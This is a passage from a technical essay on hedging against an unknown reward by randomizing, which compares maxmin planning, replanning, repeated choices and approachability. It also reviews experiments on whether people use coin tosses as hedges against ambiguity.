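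Another form of updating changes the probabilities instead. Bade cites Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff for letting an agent's preferences after news depend on its earlier plan. After heads, for instance, the agent might consider only weightings that give $r_1$ a probability of at least one half. A is then worth 0.5 and C 0.4, so the agent takes A. But it is treating heads as evidence for $r_1$, although it knows that a fair coin gives no evidence about the reward.

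Finally, the agent can evaluate whole policies once, at the start, and then follow the best one without re-evaluating it. The planning methods described earlier do this. The policy can still respond to observations that the planner anticipated, but not to a mistake in the model or a reward that the planner left out. Someone has to decide when to plan again, and an agent that does so without remembering its earlier random draws faces the original problem again.

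### Does the chance itself have value?

Bradley and Stefánsson defend caring about chances for their own sake. They begin with a case from the economist Peter Diamond, in which somebody must give an indivisible good to either Robbie or Bobbie. The two would benefit equally, yet many people would rather toss a coin than choose one of them outright, because the coin gives both a chance. To explain this preference, they suggest that a 50% chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good itself.

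This gives the person with the coin a reason to obey it. If the coin picks Robbie and the person tosses again, Bobbie has had a three-in-four chance and Robbie only one in four, so the procedure was unfair. The reason can hold even when obeying the coin is wasteful. Suppose a third person could have had the good without losing any of it, while letting a coin decide between Robbie and Bobbie uses up a small part. Giving the whole good to the third person after the toss looks efficient, but Bradley and Stefánsson argue that it would take back a chance already given to Robbie and Bobbie, and that the chance itself benefited them.

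Bradley and Stefánsson don't extend this argument to ambiguity. Their example uses an urn like the one in Raiffa's second argument, where one third of the balls are red and the shares of the other two colours are unknown. If the agent learns that one of those two colours was not drawn, the chance of red could be anything from 1/3 to 1, so the bet on red becomes ambiguous. They think it reasonable for the agent's preferences to change then, and see no lasting benefit in sticking to the old plan. They instead reject a principle they call *Reduction*, which requires the agent to rank plans in the same way as single acts with the same payoffs. An agent that rejects Reduction may prefer one bet when it has to choose at once, but plan to choose differently when it knows it will get information first.

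For a hedge that relies on a coin, they conclude that somebody who wants known chances should prefer to choose before the toss and should avoid seeing how the coin lands until the bet is placed. They regard this aversion to information as a natural result of caring about chances, not as a sign of irrationality.

Whether the fairness argument supports hedging against an unknown reward depends on what the candidate rewards stand for. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ describe what two groups of patients want from a shared clinic, a coin gives each group a chance of getting it, and overriding the coin takes that chance from one of them. If they are two guesses about what a single patient wants, nobody loses a fair chance when the planner overrides the coin, so the planner needs one of the other reasons for obeying it.

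### Fixed samplers and replanning agents

A designer can decide whether an agent can reconsider the coin's result. A *fixed sampler* computes its action probabilities once, then draws an action from them in each state and carries it out. No later step compares that action with C, so the agent follows the coin's result without needing any view about rational commitment. A *replanning agent* solves the maxmin problem again at each step, starting from its current state.

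Suppose the agent must first spend one step going through one of two one-way doors. A is available only in the left room, B only in the right room, and C in both. With $\gamma=0.9$, the best policy picks a door by tossing a fair coin, then takes A on the left or B on the right. Its expected return is 0.45 under each reward, and a fixed sampler achieves this return.

A replanning agent computes the same policy at the start and tosses the same coin. If it goes left, it can no longer reach B. When it plans again, A has a worst case of 0 and C is worth 0.4. Randomizing between A and C doesn't help, since any chance of taking A lowers the return under $r_2$. The agent therefore takes C, and it does the same if it goes right. Its return from the start is 0.36, the same as if it had considered only deterministic policies.

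An agent that knows its reward loses nothing by replanning, but a maxmin agent can, because its best policy can depend on where it starts. In the earlier example with two equally likely starting states, an agent that plans only after learning that it is in the second state chooses the option that gives 0 for certain, and its guarantee for the two states together falls from 0.25 to 0. Replanning can therefore undo a hedge even when the chance event is part of the environment and the agent has not yet tossed a coin.

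Replanning is harmless if the agent carries out each draw before it plans again and the draw completes the hedge. In the original example, the agent can compute even odds for A and B, draw one and take it at once. The risk is greatest for methods that draw a whole policy at the start and follow it for a long time, like Syed and Schapire's apprentice. If such an agent replans after its first step, it may abandon the policy it drew.

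The agent can replan safely if it keeps a short record. Let $q$ be the discounted probability, under the original plan, of reaching the agent's present position. Let $b_i$ be what the rest of the original plan contributes to the expected return under $r_i$, including the branches that the agent did not take. If $V_i$ is the return from here on under $r_i$, the agent should choose how to continue by maximizing

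$$\min_i\left[b_i+q\,V_i\right].$$

In the left-hand room, $q$ is 0.45, $b_1$ is 0 and $b_2$ is 0.45. Taking A gives 0.45 under both rewards, while C gives only 0.18 under $r_1$, so the agent takes A as planned. This applies Machina's way of counting past risks to a policy. With $K$ candidate rewards, the agent needs to remember only $K+1$ numbers. But if it later discovers a candidate it had overlooked, it also needs the original plan to work out what the branches it did not take would have earned under that reward.

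## What people choose when they can flip a coin

Theories of ambiguity aversion disagree about whether a coin toss between two ambiguous bets is worth more than either bet, the same, or less. For Akita and Nakamura's agent, it may be worth less. Experimenters can test which answer fits real people by offering them the coin toss.

### The price of a coin toss

*Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization* (Dominiak and Schnedler, 2009) reports an experiment with 90 people, mostly students, at the University of Mannheim. One urn held ten white and ten yellow balls, and another held 20 in unknown proportion. Participants valued tickets that paid 10 cents if a ball drawn from one of the urns had a given colour. They also valued a "chameleon ticket", which became a ticket for yellow from the unknown urn if a coin landed heads and a ticket for white if it landed tails. For each ticket, participants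 made 20 choices between it and a fixed payment, and the payment at which they switched gave the ticket's value.

About 55% of the participants valued bets on the known urn more highly. The table groups the 88 who gave usable answers by their attitudes to ambiguity and to the coin.

| Value of the chameleon ticket | Averse to ambiguity | Neutral | Drawn to ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the tickets for both colours | 10 | 2 | 2 |
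| Equal to one of them, or in between | 24 | 23 | 6 |
| Below the tickets for both colours | 14 | 5 | 2 |

Half of the 48 people who dislike ambiguity, shown in the first column, are in the middle row, where an agent that averages worst cases would be. More of the 48 disliked the coin than liked it. If they saw the coin as a remedy for ambiguity, most would be in the top row. Dominiak and Schnedler found no significant link between people's attitudes to ambiguity and to the coin.

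They suggest that the 14 who disliked the coin may have wanted to know their colour, keep control, or avoid a complicated bet. How people valued another of their tickets suggests that complexity played a part. For this ticket, a ball from the unknown urn decided whether the participant got a bet on heads or a sure payment that the participant had valued the same as that bet. The ball therefore should not have mattered, but 37% valued this ticket below a plain bet on heads. These people also tended to put a lower value on the chameleon ticket.

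The stakes were too small to give any one person's classification much weight. Participants stated values in steps of half a cent, so a single step could move someone from the middle row to the top or the bottom. The middle row is also hard to interpret, since someone who gave the coin no thought would end up there too.

### A free hedge, with the coin first or last

In *Hedging and Ambiguity*, Oechssler, Rau and Roomets (2016) offered participants in Heidelberg a free hedge. A bag held 24 blue and yellow marbles in unknown proportion. Each participant named one colour for heads and one for tails, and won 5 euros if the marble drawn matched the colour for the side that came up. Naming different colours gave an even chance of winning whatever the bag contained, while naming the same colour twice was an ordinary ambiguous bet. The experimenters applied the coin's result, so participants could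 not override it.

Three groups of about 60 people faced the same choice with the events in different orders. The draw came before the coin toss for the first group and after it for the second. For the third, somebody shook the coin under a cup before the participants chose, and they saw the result only afterwards. When the draw came first, about a third of the participants hedged, significantly fewer than the half expected if they had named colours at random. The share who hedged did not differ significantly with the other orders. The decision sheet had listed blue first both times, which may have encouraged people to name it twice, so Oechssler and colleagues ran another group with the list rearranged to favour hedging. The share rose to 44%, which is still below half, and the rise could be due to chance.

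They conclude that reversal of order seems to hold, meaning that people do not care whether the coin or the draw comes first. The journal version, *Hedging, ambiguity, and the reversal of order axiom* (2019), draws the same conclusion. But most of these participants ignored the hedge, so their choices don't show whether its timing would matter to them. The groups were also small enough that the experimenters would miss a real difference of 15 percentage points more than half the time. And in all three groups, they filled the bag before any coin toss. Ke and Zhang's agent, which cares about what nature settles before the toss, could therefore have hedged in every group.

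The low share of hedgers also doesn't prove that people dislike hedging. A Bayesian who thinks blue is slightly more likely than yellow will name blue both times, and Oechssler and colleagues did not measure anyone's attitude to ambiguity.

### When the payment method is a coin

Experimenters usually want several choices from each person. If they paid for all of them, a participant could bet once on each colour and be sure of winning one bet. Many experimenters therefore use the *random incentive system*, in which a die roll or coin flip determines which choice is paid. Someone who maximizes expected utility then does best by making every choice as if it were the only one.

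The die may work as Raiffa's coin for someone averse to ambiguity. Suppose a participant chooses between a known bag and an unknown bag twice, once for a bet on red and once for a bet on blue. If they pick the unknown bag both times, the die in effect decides which color they bet on, so their chance of winning is 50% whatever the bag contains. A participant who reasons this way has no need to avoid the unknown bag and looks neutral to ambiguity, while one who values each bet separately will still pick the known bag twice.

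In *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022) tested whether people use randomization to hedge against ambiguity. Participants bet on the colour of a chip drawn from one of two bags. The known bag held one red chip and one blue chip, and the unknown bag held two chips of unknown colours. A winning bet paid 10 euros from the known bag and 10.20 from the unknown one, so a person who chose the known bag gave up money to avoid ambiguity. In a control group of 84, participants picked a colour and then chose one bag, and 50% chose the known bag. Other groups chose a bag for each colour, and a die roll determined which choice counted. Only 28.7% chose the known bag twice when the die was rolled first and the result sealed in an envelope, and 25.3% did when it was rolled after the draw. The difference between these two figures could easily be chance. Two more groups, who faced six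 choices each, gave similar results.

Baillon and colleagues infer that about half of ambiguity-averse people consider each choice separately, while the other half choose as if they had combined the two choices and used the die as a hedge. If so, many earlier experiments underestimated how common ambiguity aversion is.

Awkwardly, people choosing at random would also pick the known bag half the time in one problem and a quarter of the time in both. Baillon and colleagues rule out purely random choice, because the four possible pairs of answers were far from equally common and the unknown bag twice was the most frequent. Occasional mistakes could still account for part of the drop. Suppose that half of all people are averse to ambiguity, the rest prefer the unknown bag, and everyone picks the wrong bag 15% of the time. The known bag would then get 50% of single choices, but only

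$$0.5\times0.85^2+0.5\times0.15^2\approx 37\%$$

of people would choose it twice. The observed shares are lower than that, so some people probably did behave as if they were hedging, though perhaps fewer than half of the ambiguity-averse.

A follow-up study with 215 people varied when the experimenters filled the unknown bag. The theories of Saito and of Ke and Zhang imply that a random draw cannot serve as a hedge if it happens before the bag is filled. In the groups that made one choice, filling the bag before or after the choice made no clear difference, so there was no sign that people toss coins in their heads. In two other groups, participants drew the envelope that held their paying problem before the bag was filled. The theories predict that as many people in these groups should have avoided the unknown bag as in the single-choice groups. The share was about 11 percentage points lower,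 compared with more than 20 in the main study. This smaller drop is consistent with some people caring when the bag is filled. However, the pandemic cut the study short, and even the 11-point difference was only weakly significant ($p=0.09$).

### How much people have to gain from a coin

A person who is only slightly averse to ambiguity has little reason to hedge. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent estimate of how averse people are. It reanalyses a 2014 experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided money among three assets at varying prices. Each asset paid in one of three states. One state had a known probability of one third, and the other two had unknown probabilities that added up to two thirds. Participants had no coin, but they could remove all ambiguity by buying equal amounts of the two ambiguous assets.

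Dembo and colleagues fitted a model in which a person gives weight $\alpha$ to the worst case and $1-\alpha$ to the best. A maxmin agent has $\alpha=1$, and a person with $\alpha=\tfrac12$ chooses as if the two ambiguous states were equally likely. Most of the estimates were just above one half. In the example with A, B and C, such a person values A at $1-\alpha$ and would choose C only if $\alpha$ were above 0.6. Even if they accept the coin as a full hedge, they gain only $\alpha-0.5$ from it, while a maxmin agent gains 0.5. This may be one reason why experimenters find so little demand for coins, and it means that ordinary people are poor stand-ins for an agent that considers only the worst case.

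The average doesn't show how much participants differed. The model with $\alpha$ was the better fit for 43% of them, and a model in which people treat all three states as equally likely was the better fit for 45%. Only 20 of the 154 made choices perfectly consistent with maximizing any utility function. Dembo and colleagues warn against using a single model for everyone.

### Keeping to the plan

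In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2021) studied what people do after the random event behind their hedge has happened. Their 157 participants in Rotterdam bet on a card from a bag of 200. Of the 100 odd-numbered cards, 33 were red and 67 were blue or yellow in unknown proportion, and the even-numbered cards had the same mix. Participants named one winning colour for an odd card and one for an even card, with a prize of 10 euros.

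Whether the card's number is odd or even serves as the coin flip. If $M$ odd cards are blue, betting on blue for odd and yellow for even wins on $M+(67-M)=67$ cards out of 200, whatever $M$ is. Betting on red for both wins on 66, so the hedge is slightly better. The participants then learned whether the drawn card was odd or even and chose a colour again. Now the odds of winning on blue or yellow were unknown, while red had a known chance of 33 in 100. Someone who satisfies dynamic consistency keeps the original colour. An ambiguity-averse person who satisfies consequentialism judges the remaining bets afresh and switches to red.

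Separate questions about another bag identified 51 participants as averse to ambiguity. Of these, 22 chose the hedge, and once they learned whether the card was odd or even, 17 switched to red and only four kept their colour. Among all 51, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. These figures make dynamic consistency look more common than it was, because 18 of the 51 appeared to satisfy both principles only by betting on red from the start and passing up the hedge. If those 18 are not counted as consistent, about 18% of the ambiguity-averse participants were dynamically consistent, close to the 14.5% that Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort found in a similar experiment in 2012.

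Most ambiguity-averse people who took the hedge therefore abandoned it when they could. They did not know in advance that they would choose again, so they had no reason to anticipate the switch or commit themselves against it. The experiment therefore cannot show how many would have skipped the hedge because they expected to abandon it, as the agents economists call sophisticated would. The hedge was also worth only 5 cents more than red on average. Finally, the payment method may have hidden some ambiguity aversion, as it seems to have done in Baillon and colleagues' study, because a sealed envelope decided which of four choices counted for each participant.

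### Explaining the coin to people

People may ignore a coin because they haven't realized how it affects their chance of winning. Kuzmics and colleagues tested this with the 49-ball bets, in which tossing a coin to choose between green and yellow wins 50% of the time and betting on white wins 49% of the time. Their main results cover 364 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each student made only one choice, for a $10 prize, so they couldn't hedge across several choices with one picked at random for payment.

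Some participants could choose the coin as a fourth option. The experimenters' helper would toss it after drawing the balls, and the result would decide the bet. Others could only imagine a coin. Before choosing, some participants watched one or both of two short videos, neither of which recommended a bet. The video for the coin showed that it wins half the time whichever colour of ball is drawn, which is the calculation that values the coin between A and B at 0.5. The video against it showed that the chance of winning is unknown whichever side the coin lands on, which is the calculation that values it at 0.

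| Coin on offer | Videos | White | Green or yellow | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 45% | 55% | – |
| No | For the coin | 27% | 73% | – |
| No | Both | 58% | 42% | – |
| Yes | None | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| Yes | For the coin | 29% | 4% | 67% |
| Yes | Against the coin | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| Yes | Both | 23% | 21% | 55% |

The videos contained no new facts about the bets, so choices should not have changed if everyone had already understood them. But when the coin was on offer, the videos changed choices a great deal. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that many people who bet on white in ordinary experiments have not fully understood the problem and that their choices are partly mistakes.

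Kuzmics and colleagues also conclude that people find ambiguity aversion appealing on reflection. After both videos, the share of people betting on white rose from 45% to 58% when no other option was better in every case, and fell from 37% to 23% when the coin was better in every case. An agent that is averse to ambiguity but never picks a dominated option behaves like this, and no Bayesian would bet on white in either case. The evidence for each change is weak, since the rise could be chance and the fall is borderline. The difference between 58% and 23% is much too large for chance, but they decided to test it only after seeing the data.

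The coin drew people away from green and yellow as well as from white. Some of the 55% who chose it may have been Bayesians who were indifferent between the coin and either colour. Even people who saw the video against the coin were more likely to choose it than people who saw no video. That difference could be due to chance, or people may have chosen the coin partly because the video drew their attention to it.

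No theory discussed so far easily explains the 23% who still bet on white after both videos. The toss came after the draw, when even Seo's and Saito's agents accept the coin as a hedge. Kuzmics and colleagues describe a related finding by Jabarian and Lazarus (2022), whose participants won if two draws from an urn of their choice gave the same colour. An uneven mix of colours makes a match more likely, so the urn with unknown contents was never worse than the evenly split one. Many people avoided it even though practice problems seemed to have taught them why it was better.

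### From people's choices to an agent's rule

Kuzmics and colleagues, like Ellsberg, use what people choose after reflection as their standard. This standard works well when people break a single principle they accept. Kuzmics and colleagues cite an experiment in which Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) showed people where their choices about bets with known odds conflicted with a principle they had endorsed. People changed the choice in 47% of these cases and gave up the principle in 13%.

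Two attractive principles conflict when the coin is available. One favors C, which is better than either action the coin could pick, and the other favors the coin, which is better than C under every reward. An ambiguity-averse person who notices this still has to choose which principle to give up. Counting how many people give up each one shows which they find easier to abandon, but it gives an agent no reason to do the same.

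People may avoid a bet because it is complicated, or fail to notice that they could flip a coin, but neither applies to a planner that computes its policy. The experimental results matter more directly to a planner that acts for other people and is meant to treat ambiguity as they would. A hospital, for example, could ask its patients whether they would accept a treatment chosen by coin toss, but their answers might depend heavily on which of the two calculations it showed them.

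The strongest support for the coin also comes from the conditions that suit it best. In Kuzmics and colleagues' experiment, the balls had been drawn from the urns before the toss, and the experimenters guaranteed that the bet would follow the coin. An agent that tosses its own coin and can change its mind after seeing the result is more like Bleichrodt and colleagues' participants, most of whom dropped the hedge. None of these experimenters explained both calculations to people and then left them free to reconsider after the toss.

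## Acting many times: averaging, learning and acts that cannot be undone

Most of the people in these experiments won or lost on a single bet. An agent that faces the same choice many times can also hedge by alternating between its options, and it may learn over time which reward is true.

### One flip, many flips and taking turns

Suppose the agent chooses between A and B in each of 100 rounds. The true reward stays the same throughout, and the agent never sees what it earns. It could toss a coin once and repeat the chosen action in every round, toss a coin again each round, or alternate between A and B without a coin. *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Policies* (2021) uses the term "episodic mixture" for a policy drawn once and kept for the whole run, and "step mixture" for one that is redrawn along the way. Syed and Schapire's apprentice uses an episodic mixture.

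| Policy | Expected total under either reward | Realized total |
|---|---|---|
| One flip at the start | 50 | 0 or 100, equally likely |
| A flip in each round | 50 | About 50, with a standard deviation of 5 |
| Alternation | 50 | Exactly 50 |
| C in every round | 40 | Exactly 40 |

With a coin flip in each round, the number of correct actions has the same distribution as the number of heads in 100 tosses, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{100\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac12}=5$. The number correct falls below C's 40 less than 2% of the time.

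Alternating between A and B involves no randomness. Like the combined half doses of two treatments described earlier, it is a single act with the same value whichever reward is true. Someone who thinks that flipping a coin offers no protection can therefore still hedge by alternating, and should prefer this to choosing C.

Such a person may even accept the repeated flips. Once all the coins have landed, the agent holds some sequence with $k$ rounds of A, which has a worst case of $\min(k,100-k)$. Averaging these worst cases gives

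$$50-\mathbb{E}\,|k-50|\approx 46,$$

compared with 0 for the single flip and 40 for C. With fewer than 16 rounds, luck matters more and C comes out ahead. This calculation requires the agent to value the whole sequence at once. If it values every round separately, each flip is again worth 0.

Discounting makes alternation slightly uneven, because the action that comes first counts for more. With $\gamma=0.9$ and A first, alternation returns $1/(1-\gamma^2)\approx5.26$ under $r_1$ and $\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)\approx4.74$ under $r_2$. The coin has an expected return of 5 under both, and C returns 4. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a similar example, adapted from D. J. White (1982), in which three actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Alternating between the first two is better than repeating the third under both rewards whenever $\gamma$ exceeds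 0.5. For A, B and C the threshold is 2/3, because C is worth more relative to A and B than the third action is to the first two in White's example.

The remaining gap closes if the agent always takes the action whose candidate reward has the lower discounted total so far. With $\gamma=0.9$ and A first, the sequence begins A, B, B, A, B, A, A, B, and both totals approach 5. This works for any $\gamma$ of at least 0.5, because the later rounds together then weigh at least as much as the first. If $\gamma$ is lower, no schedule can make up for the first round, and the coin flip still does better.

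If the choice recurs often enough, a designer who objects to choosing a patient's treatment by coin flip can keep the hedge by following a fixed schedule instead. But the agent must remember what it has already done. If it replans every round as though nothing had happened, and its schedule always starts with A, it will take A every round.

### Worst cases of rounds, runs and averages

Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, point out that a planner can apply a nonlinear criterion, such as the worst case, at different timescales. It can average the totals over many runs and then take the worst case. It can take the worst case of each run and then average. Or it can take the worst case of each round and add these up. The order makes no difference to a weighted sum of rewards, but it changes the ranking of the policies above:

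| Policy | Worst case of the average total | Average of each run's worst case | Sum of each round's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flip at the start | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| A flip in each round | 50 | 46 | 0 |
| Alternation | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| C in every round | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The linear program described earlier maximizes the worst-case average total, and the single flip and alternation score equally on that measure. C is best only for an agent that takes the worst case round by round. That agent assumes $r_2$ whenever it considers A and $r_1$ whenever it considers B, although it knows that only one of the two rewards is true throughout. As a result, it is certain to lose 10 out of 50.

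Taking the worst case round by round makes sense when the harm occurs in a single moment. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car collision, where the risk of injury rises steeply with the force of the impact and many light impacts don't add up to one heavy one. They contrast this with a patient who will have a treatment only once and so cares about that one outcome, and with a company that processes many videos a day and cares about average cost and speed.

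Mertens and colleagues also ran a small experiment on scheduling three workers of differing skill across three tasks that expose them to different amounts of a toxic substance. A learning algorithm that scored each month as a whole rotated the workers, keeping everyone's monthly dose near the limit. An algorithm that scored average doses mostly protected the two more skilled workers by exposing the third to more of the substance. One that scored each day separately avoided switching and kept the workers on tasks that suited their skill. They used a different learning algorithm for each criterion and only three random starts for each, so some of these differences may come from the algorithms. The table for A, B and C involves no learning, and it also shows that the timescale can change which policy is best.

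When the worst case applies to each whole run, an agent can also gain by remembering what it has earned under each candidate. In an example from the 2014 survey, an agent reaches a state with past totals of either (5, 0) or (3, 3) and must add either (4, 4) or (0, 5). After (5, 0) it should add (0, 5), which makes the lower total 5 instead of 4. After (3, 3) it should add (4, 4), which makes the lower total 7 instead of 3. If both histories are equally likely, the average worst case is 6, compared with at most 5.5 for an agent that ignores its history.

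### Steering an average towards a target

The rule of helping whichever total is behind is a simple case of an older result about repeated games. Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, studied a player who receives several payoffs at once and wants their averages to reach a target region. Here the two payoffs are what an action earns under $r_1$ and under $r_2$, and the target is the region where both averages are at least 0.5. No single round reaches it, since A gives (1, 0), B gives (0, 1) and C gives (0.4, 0.4). *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (2026) explains that a player with vector payoffs generally cannot force the target in one step, so the aim is to approach it on average over time. A target is called *approachable* if the player can do this whatever the opponent does.

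Shimkin (2015), in *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability*, describes Blackwell's strategy as steering. The agent finds the point of the target closest to its current average and chooses an action that pushes the average in that direction. After one round of A, the average is (1, 0) and the closest target point is (1, 0.5), so the agent takes B, which raises the average under $r_2$ the most. The average is then (0.5, 0.5), which is on target, so the agent may do anything. If it takes A whenever it is free to choose, it alternates between A and B. It does not need to observe its rewards, because it knows what each action would earn under each candidate.

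Blackwell's theorem also covers an opponent who can change the payoffs in every round. Lecture notes from Columbia University state the condition for a convex, closed and bounded target using half-spaces (in two dimensions, a half-space is everything on one side of a straight line). The player can approach the target if and only if, for every half-space that contains it, the player can force the expected payoff into that half-space in a single round. For suitably scaled payoffs, the distance to the target then shrinks at a rate of $2/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, from 0.2 after 100 rounds to 0.02 after 10,000.

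The ranking of the three policies reverses if such an opponent knows the agent's policy and past actions, but not the next toss, and can switch between $r_1$ and $r_2$ in each round. Against alternation, it chooses $r_2$ when the agent will play A and $r_1$ when the agent will play B, so the agent earns 0. Against the single flip, it sees the agent's first action and makes that action worthless in every later round, so the agent's expected total is 0.5. A new flip in each round still earns about 50, because the opponent has to choose before it sees the toss.

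The reward could also vary between rounds without an opponent changing it. If a clinic alternates treatments by day, and each day's patients need the opposite treatment, every patient gets the wrong one. A clinic that tosses a coin every day avoids this. Alternation is therefore the safest hedge when the agent knows that the same reward is true in every round; otherwise, repeated coin tosses are safer.

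Blackwell's theorem concerns plain averages, in which a late round counts for as much as an early one. Carmona and Sabourian (2021), in *Approachability with Discounting*, prove that for closed convex targets the same condition is necessary and sufficient when the player discounts, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1. The proviso matters because heavy discounting leaves too few important rounds for luck to even out. For a fair flip in each round, the discounted total has a standard deviation of

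$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ the total is about 50 with a standard deviation of 3.5, or 7% of the total. With $\gamma=0.9$ it is about 5 with a standard deviation of 1.15, or 23%.

### Copies that share a coin

The same arithmetic applies when many copies of an agent each act once. Suppose a hospital chain runs its planning software at 100 sites, and the same reward is true at all of them. If one coin toss chooses between A and B for every site, the total reward is 0 or 100. If each site tosses its own coin, the total is about 50. If head office assigns A to half the sites and B to the other half, the total is exactly 50.

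All three arrangements give each site an even chance of the right action, so a planner that looks at one site's expected reward has no reason to prefer any of them. The designer has to decide separately how the copies' choices should be related. It is easy to get this wrong by accident, because copies that generate pseudorandom numbers from the same starting value all draw the same action. Weak links between the draws matter too. If any two sites' choices have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the total rises from 5 to

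$$\sqrt{25\,(1+99\times0.1)}\approx16.5.$$

Separate coin tosses are a poor choice if the copies need to act alike. Cars that choose at random which side of the road to drive on should share a single toss, even though they may then all choose the less convenient side.

The sites may also have different true rewards, because their patients want different things. Any fixed assignment of treatments could then be wrong at every site, so its worst-case total is 0. Flipping a separate coin at each site still gives an expected total of 50, whatever the patients at each site want.

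Now suppose each copy considers only its own site and averages worst cases. A and B are worth 0 to it, so it takes C, and the 100 sites earn 40 in total. If the same reward is true everywhere, head office could have guaranteed 50 by dividing the sites evenly between A and B. The copies lose this hedge just as an agent does when it takes the worst case round by round.

### When the agent sees what it earns

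Taking turns forever is wasteful if the agent can find out which action is right. Grand-Clément considers a choice between two actions with the payoffs of A and B, repeated forever with $\gamma=0.9$. An agent that never sees its rewards can guarantee an expected return of only 5. If it does see them, it can pick an action by coin for the first round, keep it if it paid 1, and switch if it paid 0. Its expected return is then

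$$\frac12+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}=0.5+9=9.5.$$

Most of this improvement comes from learning. An agent that always tries A first, without flipping a coin, gets 10 under $r_1$ and 9 under $r_2$. It is guaranteed at least 9, so the coin adds only 0.5 to the guarantee.

Real agents rarely get such a clear answer. A hospital, for example, may have only a short patient questionnaire to judge whether it chose the right treatment. Suppose the agent acts once, gets a report that is right with probability $q$, and follows that report from then on. Its expected return is $0.5+9q$, which is 7.7 if the report is right 80% of the time and falls to 5, the same as flipping a coin, if the report is no better than chance. Problems with several objectives are usually set up so that no report arrives at all. The 2014 survey describes how to translate such a problem into one where a single objective is the true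 one, the agent does not know which, and its observations give no information about it.

The guarantee can drop back to 5 even when the agent sees its rewards perfectly. Grand-Clément shows that this happens if the reward set is convex (it contains every weighted average of its members), closed and bounded. For example, let $r_w$ be the reward that pays $w$ for A and $1-w$ for B in every round. If $w$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the set includes $r_{1/2}$, under which both actions always pay 0.5. Under that reward, the agent can learn nothing useful, and no policy can return more than 5.

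| True reward | Coin in every round | Try one action by coin, then keep the better one |
|---|---|---|
| $w=0$ or $w=1$ | 5 | 9.5 |
| $w=0.25$ or $w=0.75$ | 5 | 7.25 |
| $w=0.5$ | 5 | 5 |

The two policies tie under the maxmin rule, since both have a worst-case return of 5. But the policy that learns is never worse and nearly always better, so an agent should prefer it even though the rule does not require it. Minimax regret favors the learning policy, whose largest shortfall from the best achievable return is 0.5, compared with 5 for the coin. An agent that always tries A first also guarantees a return of 5 here, so once the agent can see its rewards, it doesn't need a coin to get the highest possible worst-case return.

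Adding all the weighted averages to the reward set looked harmless earlier only because the agent ignored its rewards. For a policy that responds to its rewards, adding $r_{1/2}$ introduces a possibility in which learning is useless, so the designer should include it only if it could be true. A patient may well care equally about a longer life and less pain, so a blend of those two rewards is realistic. But a patient either refused surgery in writing or did not, so a reward halfway between those two cases would not describe any patient.

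The blend $r_{1/2}$ also differs from an even chance of $r_1$ and $r_2$. An agent that gives each reward a probability of one half expects to learn which is true after one round, and can get 9.5. No prior over $r_1$ and $r_2$ gives a lower value, so in this example the best worst case still equals the value under the least favourable prior, as long as the agent assigns probabilities to the two rewards rather than blending them into one.

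### When the candidates disagree about how the world responds

An agent can sometimes learn which candidate is true without seeing any rewards, by observing the states that follow its actions. When the candidates have the same transition probabilities, these states give no information about which one is true, which is why a stochastic policy that uses only the current state was enough earlier. Memory becomes valuable when the candidates also differ in their transitions.

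Grand-Clément gives an example with a discount factor of 0.5. The agent stays in its starting state until it chooses the right action, and the wrong action yields no reward and uses up a step. In one model of the world, action 1 is right and yields 1, while in the other, action 2 is right and the return is 4.

| Policy | Return in the model where action 1 is right | Return in the model where action 2 is right | Lower of the two |
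|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always action 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Best fixed coin (action 1 with probability 0.87) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Action 1, then action 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If the agent is still in the starting state after action 1, it knows that action 2 is right. A policy without memory cannot use this information, so it has to keep choosing at random with the same unequal probabilities. Trying action 1 and then action 2 guarantees a return of 1 without randomness. No policy can guarantee more, because the return is never more than 1 in the model where action 1 is right.

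In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the best policy needs both memory and randomization. Every second step, the agent chooses between two actions. One leads to a good state with reward 1 and the other to a bad state with reward 0, and then the agent returns to the start. The same action always leads to the good state, but the agent doesn't know which one it is. With $\gamma=0.9$, tossing a coin at every visit to the start guarantees an expected return of 2.37. Tossing a coin only for the first choice, then repeating that action if it led to the good state and switching if it didn't, guarantees 4.29. If the agent always tries the same action first, this falls to 3.84. As with observed rewards, the advantage over tossing a coin at every visit disappears in the worst case if the candidates include a model where both actions lead to the good state half the time.

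Memory makes planning much harder. With two candidate models that differ in their transitions, finding the policy with the best worst case is NP-hard in general, so the easy linear program is no longer available. Grand-Clément shows that a planner can limit how long it uses its memory. Distant rewards count for little, so it can follow the best plan for a while and then switch to any fixed rule. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, a plan that uses its memory for 44 steps loses less than 0.1. But the number of histories grows so fast that even 44 steps may be far too many to plan for exactly.

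### Acts that cannot be undone

Averaging, alternating and learning all rely on the agent being able to choose again. An irreversible act ends that, and a small chance of it in each step adds up. If a policy closes a hospital ward for good with a probability of 1% in each step, the probability that it does so within 500 steps is

$$1-0.99^{500}\approx0.993.$$

To keep the total probability of closing the ward at 1%, the policy would have to limit the probability at each step to about 0.002%.

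An agent that computes its hedge one step at a time can miss this. Suppose that under $r_1$ each step earns 1 if the ward is closed and 0 if it is open, and that under $r_2$ the reverse holds. In any single step, closing the ward with probability one half gives the best worst case. If the agent does this at every step while the ward is open, the ward will almost certainly close within the first ten steps. Over 500 steps, the expected total under $r_2$ is about 1.

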